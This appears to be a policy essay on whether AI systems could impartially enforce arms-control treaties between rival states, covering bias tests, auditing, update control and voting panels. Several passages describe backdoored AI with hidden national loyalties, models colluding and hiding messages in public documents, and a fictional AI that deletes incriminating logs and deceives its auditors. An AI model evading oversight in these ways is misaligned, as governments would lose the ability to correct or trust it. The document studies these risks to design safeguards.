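In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of the name-swap test. They wrote 61 scenarios involving war crimes, aggression and other violations, filled in pairs of countries, and reversed the roles. They asked seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China to classify the act, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each model's answers before and after the reversal and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

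All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The extra unevenness ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B. This difference matters more than the raw score because the models also gave uneven answers about invented countries. On average, unevenness was highest for China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine.

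The most worrying result for an enforcer is that some models took a complaint seriously for one country but not for another. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but accepted it for the other in 22.3% of the contested pairs, compared with 14.2% for the larger Qwen3.5-397B and at most 2.8% for the other five models. Both Qwen models were also much less even-handed in scenarios involving China. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored as the most even-handed model overall, partly because it refused to answer both versions of some scenarios.

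These scores don't measure how often an enforcer would change its verdict, because many of the differences were in wording or emphasis. Abboud and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to low, while a treaty enforcer would presumably be allowed to use it. In both model families that they tested at two sizes, the larger model was more even-handed. But the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and it is hard to say how even-handed they would be.

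It is clearer that models are biased than which countries they favour. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tested two American models, one French and one Chinese for bias concerning the five permanent members of the Security Council. Across five tests, the models generally leaned towards the United States, Britain and France, and against China and Russia. The Chinese model, Qwen3-30B, followed much of this pattern, so a model does not necessarily favour the country where it was made.

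In one test, the models had to vote on 66 failed draft resolutions as each country's representative. All four portrayed the three Western members as more supportive of the drafts than they had been. In another, the researchers told the models that a resolution had been vetoed, although it had passed, and asked who had most likely cast the veto. The French model, Mistral-22B-Small, named Russia in 584 of about 654 answers and never named Britain.

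That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia has used its veto often in recent decades and Britain has not used its veto since 1989, so Russia is a reasonable guess. The supposed bias against China in two other tests depends on a ranking that the researchers built from votes on failed drafts. The less often a country sponsors drafts of a given kind, the more credit it gets for supporting them and the less it loses for opposing them. China ranks first in most categories, but a different weighting might rank it lower. The models are also small and rather old.

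Choi and colleagues define bias as a gap between how a model represents a country and how that country behaves, and they think this definition suits international relations better than treating all countries as identical. They may be right when it comes to deciding where to send inspectors, since a state with a record of hiding sites deserves more attention. But it would be a bad standard for deciding guilt. A state that cheated ten years ago should not lose a case today on evidence that would have cleared its rival, unless the treaty makes past conduct relevant.

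There is less evidence on how models behave across languages. Abboud and colleagues tested only English, but they cite bilingual audits in which some models' answers changed with the language and moved closer to official state positions. That would be a serious fault in an enforcer that read one party's records in Chinese and the other's in English.

Telling a model to be fair does not seem to be enough to make it neutral. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect. Switching the country labels sometimes led the models to detect the inconsistency and sometimes made them more biased.

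### A fair judge of unfair rules

An enforcer that applies an agreement impartially also enforces any advantage the agreement gives some parties over others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is accordingly a template for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, while the five accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer.

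This also complicates the name-swap test. If testers swapped Japan and the United States in a case about building a bomb, the correct verdict would change, because the treaty gives the two countries different rights. The testers would have to swap the countries' legal status along with their names. The enforcer could then pass the test even though Japan would still have fewer rights under the treaty.

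Even enforcement of an AI treaty could easily preserve an inequality between states. Suppose one state has 10 million advanced chips and another has 2 million, and they agree to freeze their stocks. An enforcer that applied the freeze evenly would preserve the first state's five-to-one advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. The weaker state might accept this if it expected to fall further behind without a treaty. If it later found a way to catch up, the treaty would look much worse to it, and the stronger state would have little reason to change the terms.

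People tend to enforce unequal treaties loosely. Inspectors arrive late, governments overlook small breaches, and a state that has grown stronger can often get a rule quietly relaxed. Some of this is corruption or weakness, but it also lets an old bargain adjust to new circumstances. A tireless enforcer would remove that flexibility, so the parties would have to adjust the treaty themselves, perhaps by agreeing at the start that their two limits will gradually converge.

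An enforcer could also make a balanced treaty unequal by enforcing only the clauses it can measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for a promise that the parties would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors can weigh uranium but can't measure good faith, and the non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their side. A treaty that capped one country's chips in exchange for another country's vague promise to share the benefits of AI would have the same defect. Even a neutral enforcer could not hold the second country to its promise unless the treaty specified amounts and dates.

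## Who would build, host and update it?

Rivals who agree on what neutrality means still have to find someone to build the enforcer. In late 2026, the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with openly available weights come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. An enforcer for a treaty between the United States and China would therefore almost certainly start with a model made in one of the two countries it was meant to police. Switzerland or Singapore could house the computers, but neither could currently build a model as good.

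### Where a builder could favour itself

The builder's opportunities begin before the model exists and continue for as long as it is in use.

| Stage | What a dishonest builder could do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Slant the material towards its own view of past disputes | Rivals read the data |
| Training process | Reward findings that suit it, or give the model a hidden loyalty | Rivals watch the training and repeat it |
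| Chips | Alter results or send out secrets | Rivals run the same case on other makers' chips |
| Data centre | Swap in a different model, read the files or cut the power | Guards, seals and a fingerprint of the approved model |
| Updates | Install a biased version after everyone has approved a fair one | Rivals repeat all the checks for each version |

Rivals can check fairly well which model the hardware is running. Anyone with a copy of the approved model can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the data centre is running the same file. They can also compare answers from rival computers, as in Cankaya's sealed room. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, the parties would have to agree on how closely the answers must match. But neither check shows whether the approved model is biased towards the state that trained it.

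### Four ways to divide the work

The quickest arrangement is for one state, or a company in it, to build the enforcer while the other states audit it. The builder would keep its trade secrets, and if a hidden loyalty were discovered in the model, it would be clear who was responsible. But the builder could tamper with the model at any stage, and the auditors would know only what they could find in the builder's records and the finished model. If the builder knew the auditors' tests, it could keep training the model until it passed.

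If the parties build the system jointly, engineers from each side choose the data and watch the training together. Either side could still cheat, but the other side's specialists would be there to catch it. Engineers from whichever side is ahead would also be teaching a rival how to build better AI. The parties could avoid some of this by starting from a model that is already public. The best public models are Chinese, however, so the United States would have to trust a model built by a Chinese company. Joint building also protects only the states that take part in it. The United States and China could agree to make the enforcer lenient towards both of them, and the treaty's smaller members would struggle to notice.

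An international agency would give those smaller members a say. Its own staff, its chip suppliers and the country where it trained the model would be best placed to tamper with the system, but auditors from any member state might catch them. In Iraq, American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the equipment of UNSCOM's inspectors, which suggests that international status is weak protection if a member state supplies the tools. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, while the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars, so a new agency would probably have to license a company's model and adapt it. That would bring back most of the problems of letting one state build the system.

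Finally, a third country could host a system that somebody else had built. Neither rival could then cut off the system's electricity or send police into the building, but the host could. The host's intelligence service could also read the files, perhaps at an ally's request. The parties could station their own guards and technicians there to watch for interference.

Crypto AG shows the risk of relying on a host's reputation. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments for diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell machines with codes they could break to many of its customers. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in 2020.

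Customers could check that the machines scrambled and unscrambled messages as advertised, but only an expert would find the weakness in the mathematics. Most of the staff didn't know about it, including a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 after becoming suspicious. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The Soviet Union and China, which distrusted the firm's Western connections, never bought its machines. An AI enforcer could likewise be based in a respectable country and pass every ordinary test while serving whoever had trained it.

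Joint building offers the best chance, of the four arrangements, of catching a party that cheats during training, when tampering is hardest to detect from the finished system. The parties could combine it with shared hosting by running identical copies in each rival's territory and in a third country. If one host altered its copy, that copy's answers would stop matching the others. Identical copies are a weaker safeguard than separate enforcers built by each rival, because any flaw introduced in training would be present in every copy.

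### A measuring device for two suspicious owners

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for international inspectors to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons did not go back into weapons. They tried to develop equipment that every side could trust. The devices would have an information barrier, like CIVET's, and would measure a sealed container and show a green light if it held at least an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

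The host had to be sure that the device would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that a green light meant plutonium was present. These needs conflicted because either side could rig the device if left alone with it. The host also would not want inspectors to take the device home and examine it after it had measured a secret object.

Specialists often suggest random selection to address this. Suppose the host builds ten copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and five others to take apart. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will take it apart. Rigging more copies makes discovery more likely.

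The initiative ended in 2002 with prototypes and a draft agreement, but it never brought any weapons material under inspection. By then neither government was pressing hard to go ahead, so the technology may not have been the main obstacle.

Random selection would work well for an AI enforcer's computers and network equipment, but it wouldn't help with the model, because all copies are identical. If one has a hidden loyalty, they all do, and examining one doesn't reliably reveal it.

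### How well can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally most of the time but favours a particular person or state in certain circumstances. Researchers have created such models to see whether auditors can catch them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a secret loyalty to one politician, then tried five ways of exposing it by questioning the models without examining their internals.

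None of the five methods worked when the auditor didn't know who the beneficiary was, even if the auditor knew what would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor did know the beneficiary, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts. A treaty between two rivals is closer to the second case, because each side has an obvious suspect. That detection rate is still poor, though each figure comes from only 30 attempts.

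Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how suspicious the conversations were in random samples of 100 from the training data. Where about 3% of the data was tainted, the model gave three conversations its highest rating, and one of them was tainted. One real find would be enough to start an investigation. But a builder might taint far less of the data. If one conversation in 10,000 were tainted, a sample of 100 would include one only about 1% of the time, so auditors would need machines to read everything. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might make tainted data look innocent.

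*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools for examining the models' inner workings helped less. Success also varied widely by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

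The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so auditors could probably do better now. But it knew that each model was hiding something. A treaty auditor would have to decide whether there was anything to find, and would face a government's best efforts to hide it.

Even better auditors may miss a backdoor, a secret way to change a model's answers. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable. One result is about classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "compliant" and "in breach". Auditors who can only put questions to a classifier could not, with any realistic amount of computing power, find even one case that a tampered version would treat differently from an untampered one. A second result extends this to auditors who can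 see all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network. Both results assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

The second result does not cover today's large language models, and nobody has shown that a state could hide a complicated political loyalty this thoroughly. But the proof rules out a general method of certifying a finished model by questioning it. The parties would need to control the training together, including the random numbers it uses. They might also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, which Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 is possible for some simple kinds of function.

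### What outside auditors could vouch for in 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, draws on more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

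A rival state would need something like level 4 from the start, because it fears that the builder will deceive it. Current audits mostly assume that the builder wants to know about its own mistakes.

The American nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has done some of the most thorough audits. Four companies, all American, took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from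 the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, treaty partners can't rely on that once it is capable enough to police a superpower. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but a treaty partner would worry that the company or its government might engineer it.

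The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), sharing extensive confidential data, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the auditors agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

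The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's conclusions if the evidence were redacted. It would want its own experts inside the company, and a company that redacts evidence to protect its lead over commercial competitors would resist that even more.

Some of the difficulty is scientific. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on safety tests because it has learned to pass them, even if it isn't safe.

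### Carl Shulman's route to a shared model

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* and the 2011 abstract on arms races, discussed how rivals might come to trust the same AI. He thinks the problem is relatively easy once AI is a mature technology, because each country could train its own system from textbook methods and ask it for advice. The hard period comes earlier, when one country is well ahead. The country behind can't judge the leader's model without access to it, and the leader may not want to hand over the weights, because much of its bargaining power comes from them.

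Shulman compares the task to checking Microsoft Windows for American backdoors. Russian or Chinese experts might find one flaw and refuse to buy the software, but they could never be sure they had found them all. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides could inspect all the data and then retrain the model from scratch to see whether they got the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic, since people have deliberately hidden vulnerabilities in software whose code anyone can read. Retraining would show that the builder had described its training process truthfully, but that process could still be designed to plant a backdoor. He does think detailed records help, because each one is another place where a cheat might make a mistake.

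He thinks people matter as well as technology, and that each side should have experts it trusts among those who create, train or audit the model. A Chinese official who can't interpret the model's weights may still believe a Chinese engineer who spent a year watching the training.

His most interesting suggestion is that a weaker AI system could cross-examine a stronger one, so the weaker side wouldn't have to trust the enforcer. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If the enforcer accused China of an illegal training run, China's own, less capable model could demand the relevant logs, check the arithmetic and look for contradictions. Developers could test the rules of questioning in advance by training a strong model to lie and seeing whether a weaker one caught it.

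This should work better against false accusations than against favouritism. The accused can check the claims in an accusation, but when an enforcer overlooks its maker's violations, the other side has no claim to check and may not know which questions to ask. It could demand an account of every file the enforcer had examined, but judging that account would mean repeating much of the enforcer's work.

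Governments have reasons besides treaties to work on finding backdoors in AI systems. Shulman points out that the American military should be wary of a contractor whose AI system might switch loyalties when given a code word. Tools for finding such backdoors could also help with a treaty, although a government that was good at finding them might prefer to keep its methods secret.

### Letting AI systems do the designing

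If people struggle to audit an enforcer, they may be tempted to leave the auditing to AI systems that understand it better. *AI 2027* and its sequel dramatise the risk through Consensus-1, which carries secret terms agreed by the AI systems that designed it. A milder version of the risk exists without a conspiracy, because AI systems already do much of the coding at the leading companies. An enforcer built today would therefore be partly their work, even if the treaty didn't mention their role.

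When engineers build the enforcer, the parties mainly have to worry that it will be loyal to a government or company. If AI systems choose its training data and write its tests, it might also inherit goals from them that no government wanted. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that one model can pass traits to another through data that looks harmless. A human team could therefore read everything the AI systems had written for the enforcer and miss the problem.

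Using AI auditors to check AI designers helps only if the auditors don't share the designers' faults, so models from the same family would be a poor choice. The parties could limit the designers to work that people or older, better-understood systems can check, and reject any part that nobody can explain. This would probably produce a less capable enforcer. The parties would also find it hard to insist on these limits if time was short and both sides' AI systems were recommending a more capable one.

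### Who controls the updates?

The enforcer will need updates, because people will find security flaws and states will invent new ways to cheat. Whoever can install those updates can make the enforcer favor some states over others without reopening the treaty. A builder that is honest in the first year might no longer be by the fifth, perhaps after an election or a takeover.

This kind of attack has already happened with ordinary software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose programs manage computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and American government departments were among the victims. The updates carried a valid digital signature proving that they came from SolarWinds, but the company didn't know they contained the malicious code.

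A treaty could require that the enforcer's hardware accept an update only if, say, the United States, China and an international agency had each approved it with a secret key. No state could then change the system alone. But each party could also block repairs, and a state that was exploiting a flaw would have reason to delay the repair by asking for more tests. If any two of the three keys were enough, a single state couldn't block a repair, but a state that controlled or had stolen the agency's key could install any update it liked.

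Careful checking also takes time. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a full audit takes 60 days and someone finds a serious flaw every 30 days. Unless the auditors can check several repairs at once, they will fall further and further behind. The parties could allow quick fixes to the surrounding software and reserve the full audit for changes to the model's weights. But that software controls what evidence reaches the model, so a small change there could hide a data centre from it.

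A safer emergency rule would let any party demand a return to the last version that everyone had approved, but not install anything new. The old version would still have the old flaw, but the parties would know about it. They would also have to protect the update rules. Shulman argued that an AI soldier or police officer that refuses illegal orders is no use if it lets someone illegally reprogram it to obey them. An enforcer that resisted reprogramming would also have to recognise lawful attempts to reprogram, stop or overrule it.

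## Would separate enforcers built by rivals be more trustworthy?

If nobody can prove that a single enforcer is free of hidden loyalties, each bloc could build its own. The United States and its allies would train one system, China and its partners another, and a third group of countries might also train one. All of them would examine the same evidence about a suspected breach, and a voting rule in the treaty would combine their verdicts into one finding. A bloc could keep its training methods secret, because its rivals would not have to trust its enforcer as long as they could outvote it.

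Engineers have used a version of this idea for decades. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same job and a computer compares the results. It works well only if the programs make different mistakes.

### What voting can and can't fix

Suppose each of three enforcers wrongly accuses a compliant state in 2% of cases and misses 10% of real breaches. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Under majority rule, a false alarm requires at least two enforcers to err on the same case. The chance of that is

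3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two can err, and the second covers the case where all three err. The same formula gives a 2.8% chance of missing a real breach. Other rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

| Who must find a breach | False alarms | Missed violations | False alarms with a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
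| A single enforcer, for comparison | 2% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| At least two of three | 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27.1% | 1.0% |

Of the three, only majority rule produces both fewer false alarms and fewer unpunished breaches than a single enforcer. Unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but leaves more than a quarter of real breaches unpunished.

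The last column adds a 1% chance that something makes all three enforcers accuse the same innocent state at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The cause might be a forged log, a broken sensor or a clause that every model misreads in the same way. Under majority rule, this added risk raises the false-alarm rate about ninefold. Adding enforcers doesn't help, because the shared fault would affect them all.

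Giving every enforcer the same evidence is fair, but it creates one of these shared faults. Separate sensors for each bloc would reduce the danger, though the inspected state would have to let three sets of equipment into its data centres.

### Two partisans and a casting vote

The arithmetic also assumes that every enforcer is trying to be accurate. Judges at the International Court of Justice have voted for their own countries about 90% of the time, and a government could train its enforcer to favor it even more often.

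With only two enforcers, no voting rule solves this problem. If both must agree before anyone is punished, each state can protect itself by building an enforcer that never convicts it. If either can convict alone, each state can have its rival convicted whenever it likes.

A third enforcer breaks the tie, but when the other two are partisan, it decides every case. If State A is accused, A's enforcer votes to acquit and B's votes to convict, so the error rates return to 2% and 10%, the same as for a single enforcer. If A's enforcer is partisan but B's is honest, a conviction requires votes from both B's enforcer and the third, so the system misses 19% of A's violations.

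The third enforcer raises the same question of who could build one that both sides trust. The builder would need to be independent of both blocs and good enough at AI to produce a competent judge. If it adapted a Chinese open-weight model, China might in effect have two votes. Both sides would also have a strong reason to hack or bribe the builder, since its system would hold the deciding vote.

Five enforcers would be safer. If two were partisans that cancelled each other out, a majority of the other three would decide, which restores the original 0.1% and 2.8%. But this requires three competent, independent builders outside the two rival governments, and finding even one is hard.

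The parties could test for partisanship by staging 20 breaches by State A and counting how many A's enforcer missed. An unbiased enforcer with a 10% miss rate would miss about two, and would miss eight or more in only about four of every 10,000 such tests. An enforcer that shielded A only when something vital was at stake might still pass.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The best-known test of independence used a problem close to treaty enforcement. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter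 the experiment, and the researchers then ran it through a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

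About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which means checking for angles of both zero and 180 degrees, but several students checked for only one. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

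*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The systems used models from several American companies and from China's Alibaba and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written with different companies' coding tools still failed together. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

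Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times.

However, the average combines two very different groups. About 68% of the trios never failed, while the rest failed roughly 416 times each on average because at least two of their members shared much the same fault. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same. Voting worked very well against mistakes unique to one program but was nearly useless against this common one. An AI treaty enforcer would probably benefit from voting in the same uneven way.

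### Language models often agree on the wrong answer

An enforcer would have to interpret documents as well as run calculations, and language models share mistakes there too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers.

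Models from the same company shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Better models might therefore make a panel of enforcers more accurate while making its remaining mistakes harder to outvote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel much like the one a treaty might use, with nine models from seven American, Chinese and French families. For each pair of sentences, the models judged whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human readers had chosen it.

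Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula,

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A φ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges always fail together. The nine models had a φ of 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, three enforcers would be worth about 1.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6.

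When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did little or no better than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. These were mostly 2025 models, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so the 9% error rate is weak evidence of how often a modern enforcer would err. The gap between the real panel and an independent one is more relevant, because treaty disputes will also tend to be hard cases.

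The pattern extends to law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Models do not always fail together, and how much their errors overlap seems to depend heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 tasks, although a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. The parties would therefore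 have to measure the overlap on treaty cases.

The parties could rule out a large overlap that way, but not a small one. If three enforcers err independently, requiring unanimity would give a false-alarm rate of 0.0008%. To be 95% confident that the actual rate is that low, the parties would need about 375,000 compliant cases in a row without a unanimous false alarm. Butler and Finelli made the same objection about aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at very low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

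Separate enforcers look more useful against national bias. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examined how models describe ethnic communities that live on both sides of a border. One kind of error, which the paper calls political substitution, appeared only in two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Max, and never in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The numbers are small, with nine instances from Qwen, but a rival's model could catch this kind of error.

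Agreement between an American and a Chinese enforcer would therefore be fairly good evidence that neither country's politics had decided the case, but much weaker evidence that the finding was correct.

### When one model learns from another

Rival models may also share mistakes because one was trained on the other's outputs. In this practice, called distillation, the model that produces the outputs is usually stronger, and the model trained on them can pick up its errors along with its skills.

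In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had sent millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The agencies said that DeepSeek had used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

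Distillation is a standard technique among AI developers. In their advisory, the American agencies call it legitimate and useful in research, but object to the scale on which the companies use it and to their evasion of access restrictions. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and say it makes training a leading model much faster and cheaper.

If a Chinese enforcer had learned to judge evidence from an American model's answers, the two systems might make the same mistakes, whether or not the companies broke any rules. The Chinese government might have more cause to worry than the American one, since its enforcer could have absorbed American assumptions about what counts as a violation.

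Banning distillation between the enforcers would help, but it wouldn't make them independent. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* came from competing American companies, and their errors still had an average correlation of 0.77. The parties would do better to require each builder to disclose which models supplied its training data, and to test the finished enforcers for shared errors whatever the builders disclose.

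### Could the enforcers collude?

Besides making the same mistake by accident, enforcers might cooperate on purpose. Carl Shulman described this problem to Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Many safety plans rely on one AI system to police others, but if all the systems would like to take power and see a chance to act together, none has a reason to stop the rest.

Using enforcers built by rivals offers some protection because the systems may have picked up different goals, but systems with different goals can still make a deal. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the stolen American system Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart join forces because each would probably end up powerless alone. Although their governments are enemies, the two systems share an interest in deceiving both governments.

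The parties could limit the enforcers' opportunities to coordinate by running each one on isolated hardware and letting it output only a verdict. Shulman doubts that people could block every channel between AI systems in wide use. The systems could hide messages in public web pages or scientific papers, using references that mean nothing to a human reader, and some coordination might need no explicit message. An enforcer that reads a file, returns "yes" or "no" and then resets is much easier to isolate than one that runs inspections and commands drones.

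### When two models audit each other

Rivals might try to catch a disloyal enforcer by having their systems inspect each other. The 2026 scenario includes such an audit, before Agent-4's theft becomes known. The US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competing American company's flagship system, to evaluate each other. Officials give isolated copies of each system the other's complete memory and output logs. Over a week, the copies run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise.

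Elara-3 is honest and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, and it points out everything in Elara-3's record that looks suspicious. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts down Agent-4 because it is more likely than not misaligned, and keeps Elara-3 running under strict controls.

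In China, experts study the published audit results with help from their own AI system, which is secretly Agent-4's ally and steers them towards doubting the American conclusion. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. The audit has increased the disagreement between the two countries.

This is fiction, and its author made Agent-4 the more capable system. He also thinks honest systems have an advantage, because a false account has to be invented and can contain gaps. An audit under a treaty could use that advantage better than the audit in the story does. If a device outside the enforcer's control fingerprinted its logs as they were produced, the enforcer could not alter them later without detection. The harder problem is that people would still have to decide which of two sophisticated arguments to believe, and they might ask one of the systems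 on trial for advice.

### What to do when they disagree

Some existing systems run two programs and don't choose between them when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

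Both designs depend on a safe default to fall back on, and an arms treaty may not have one. Doing nothing while the enforcers disagree is safe if the accused state is innocent, but it could be disastrous if that state is weeks away from a decisive advantage.

As a partial substitute, the parties could make the response depend on the number of votes. One vote could trigger a closer inspection. Two could pause the disputed activity and preserve its records. Even three should not lead straight to heavy penalties or force, since a shared fault could lead all three enforcers to make the same mistake. People would first check the evidence, ideally with a sensor or method that none of the enforcers had used.

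With the independent error rates assumed earlier, 1,000 compliant cases would lead to about 59 extra inspections and one unnecessary pause. At least one enforcer would notice a real breach 99.9% of the time. A partisan enforcer could still demand inspections to harass its rival, so the treaty would have to limit how many it could trigger alone.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when an institution's AI systems can't resolve a disagreement, it should choose an option that may be imperfect but is definitely not catastrophic. Pausing the disputed activity fits that description if the accused can resume it later with little harm, but fits badly if the activity is a missile defence that the state needs immediately.

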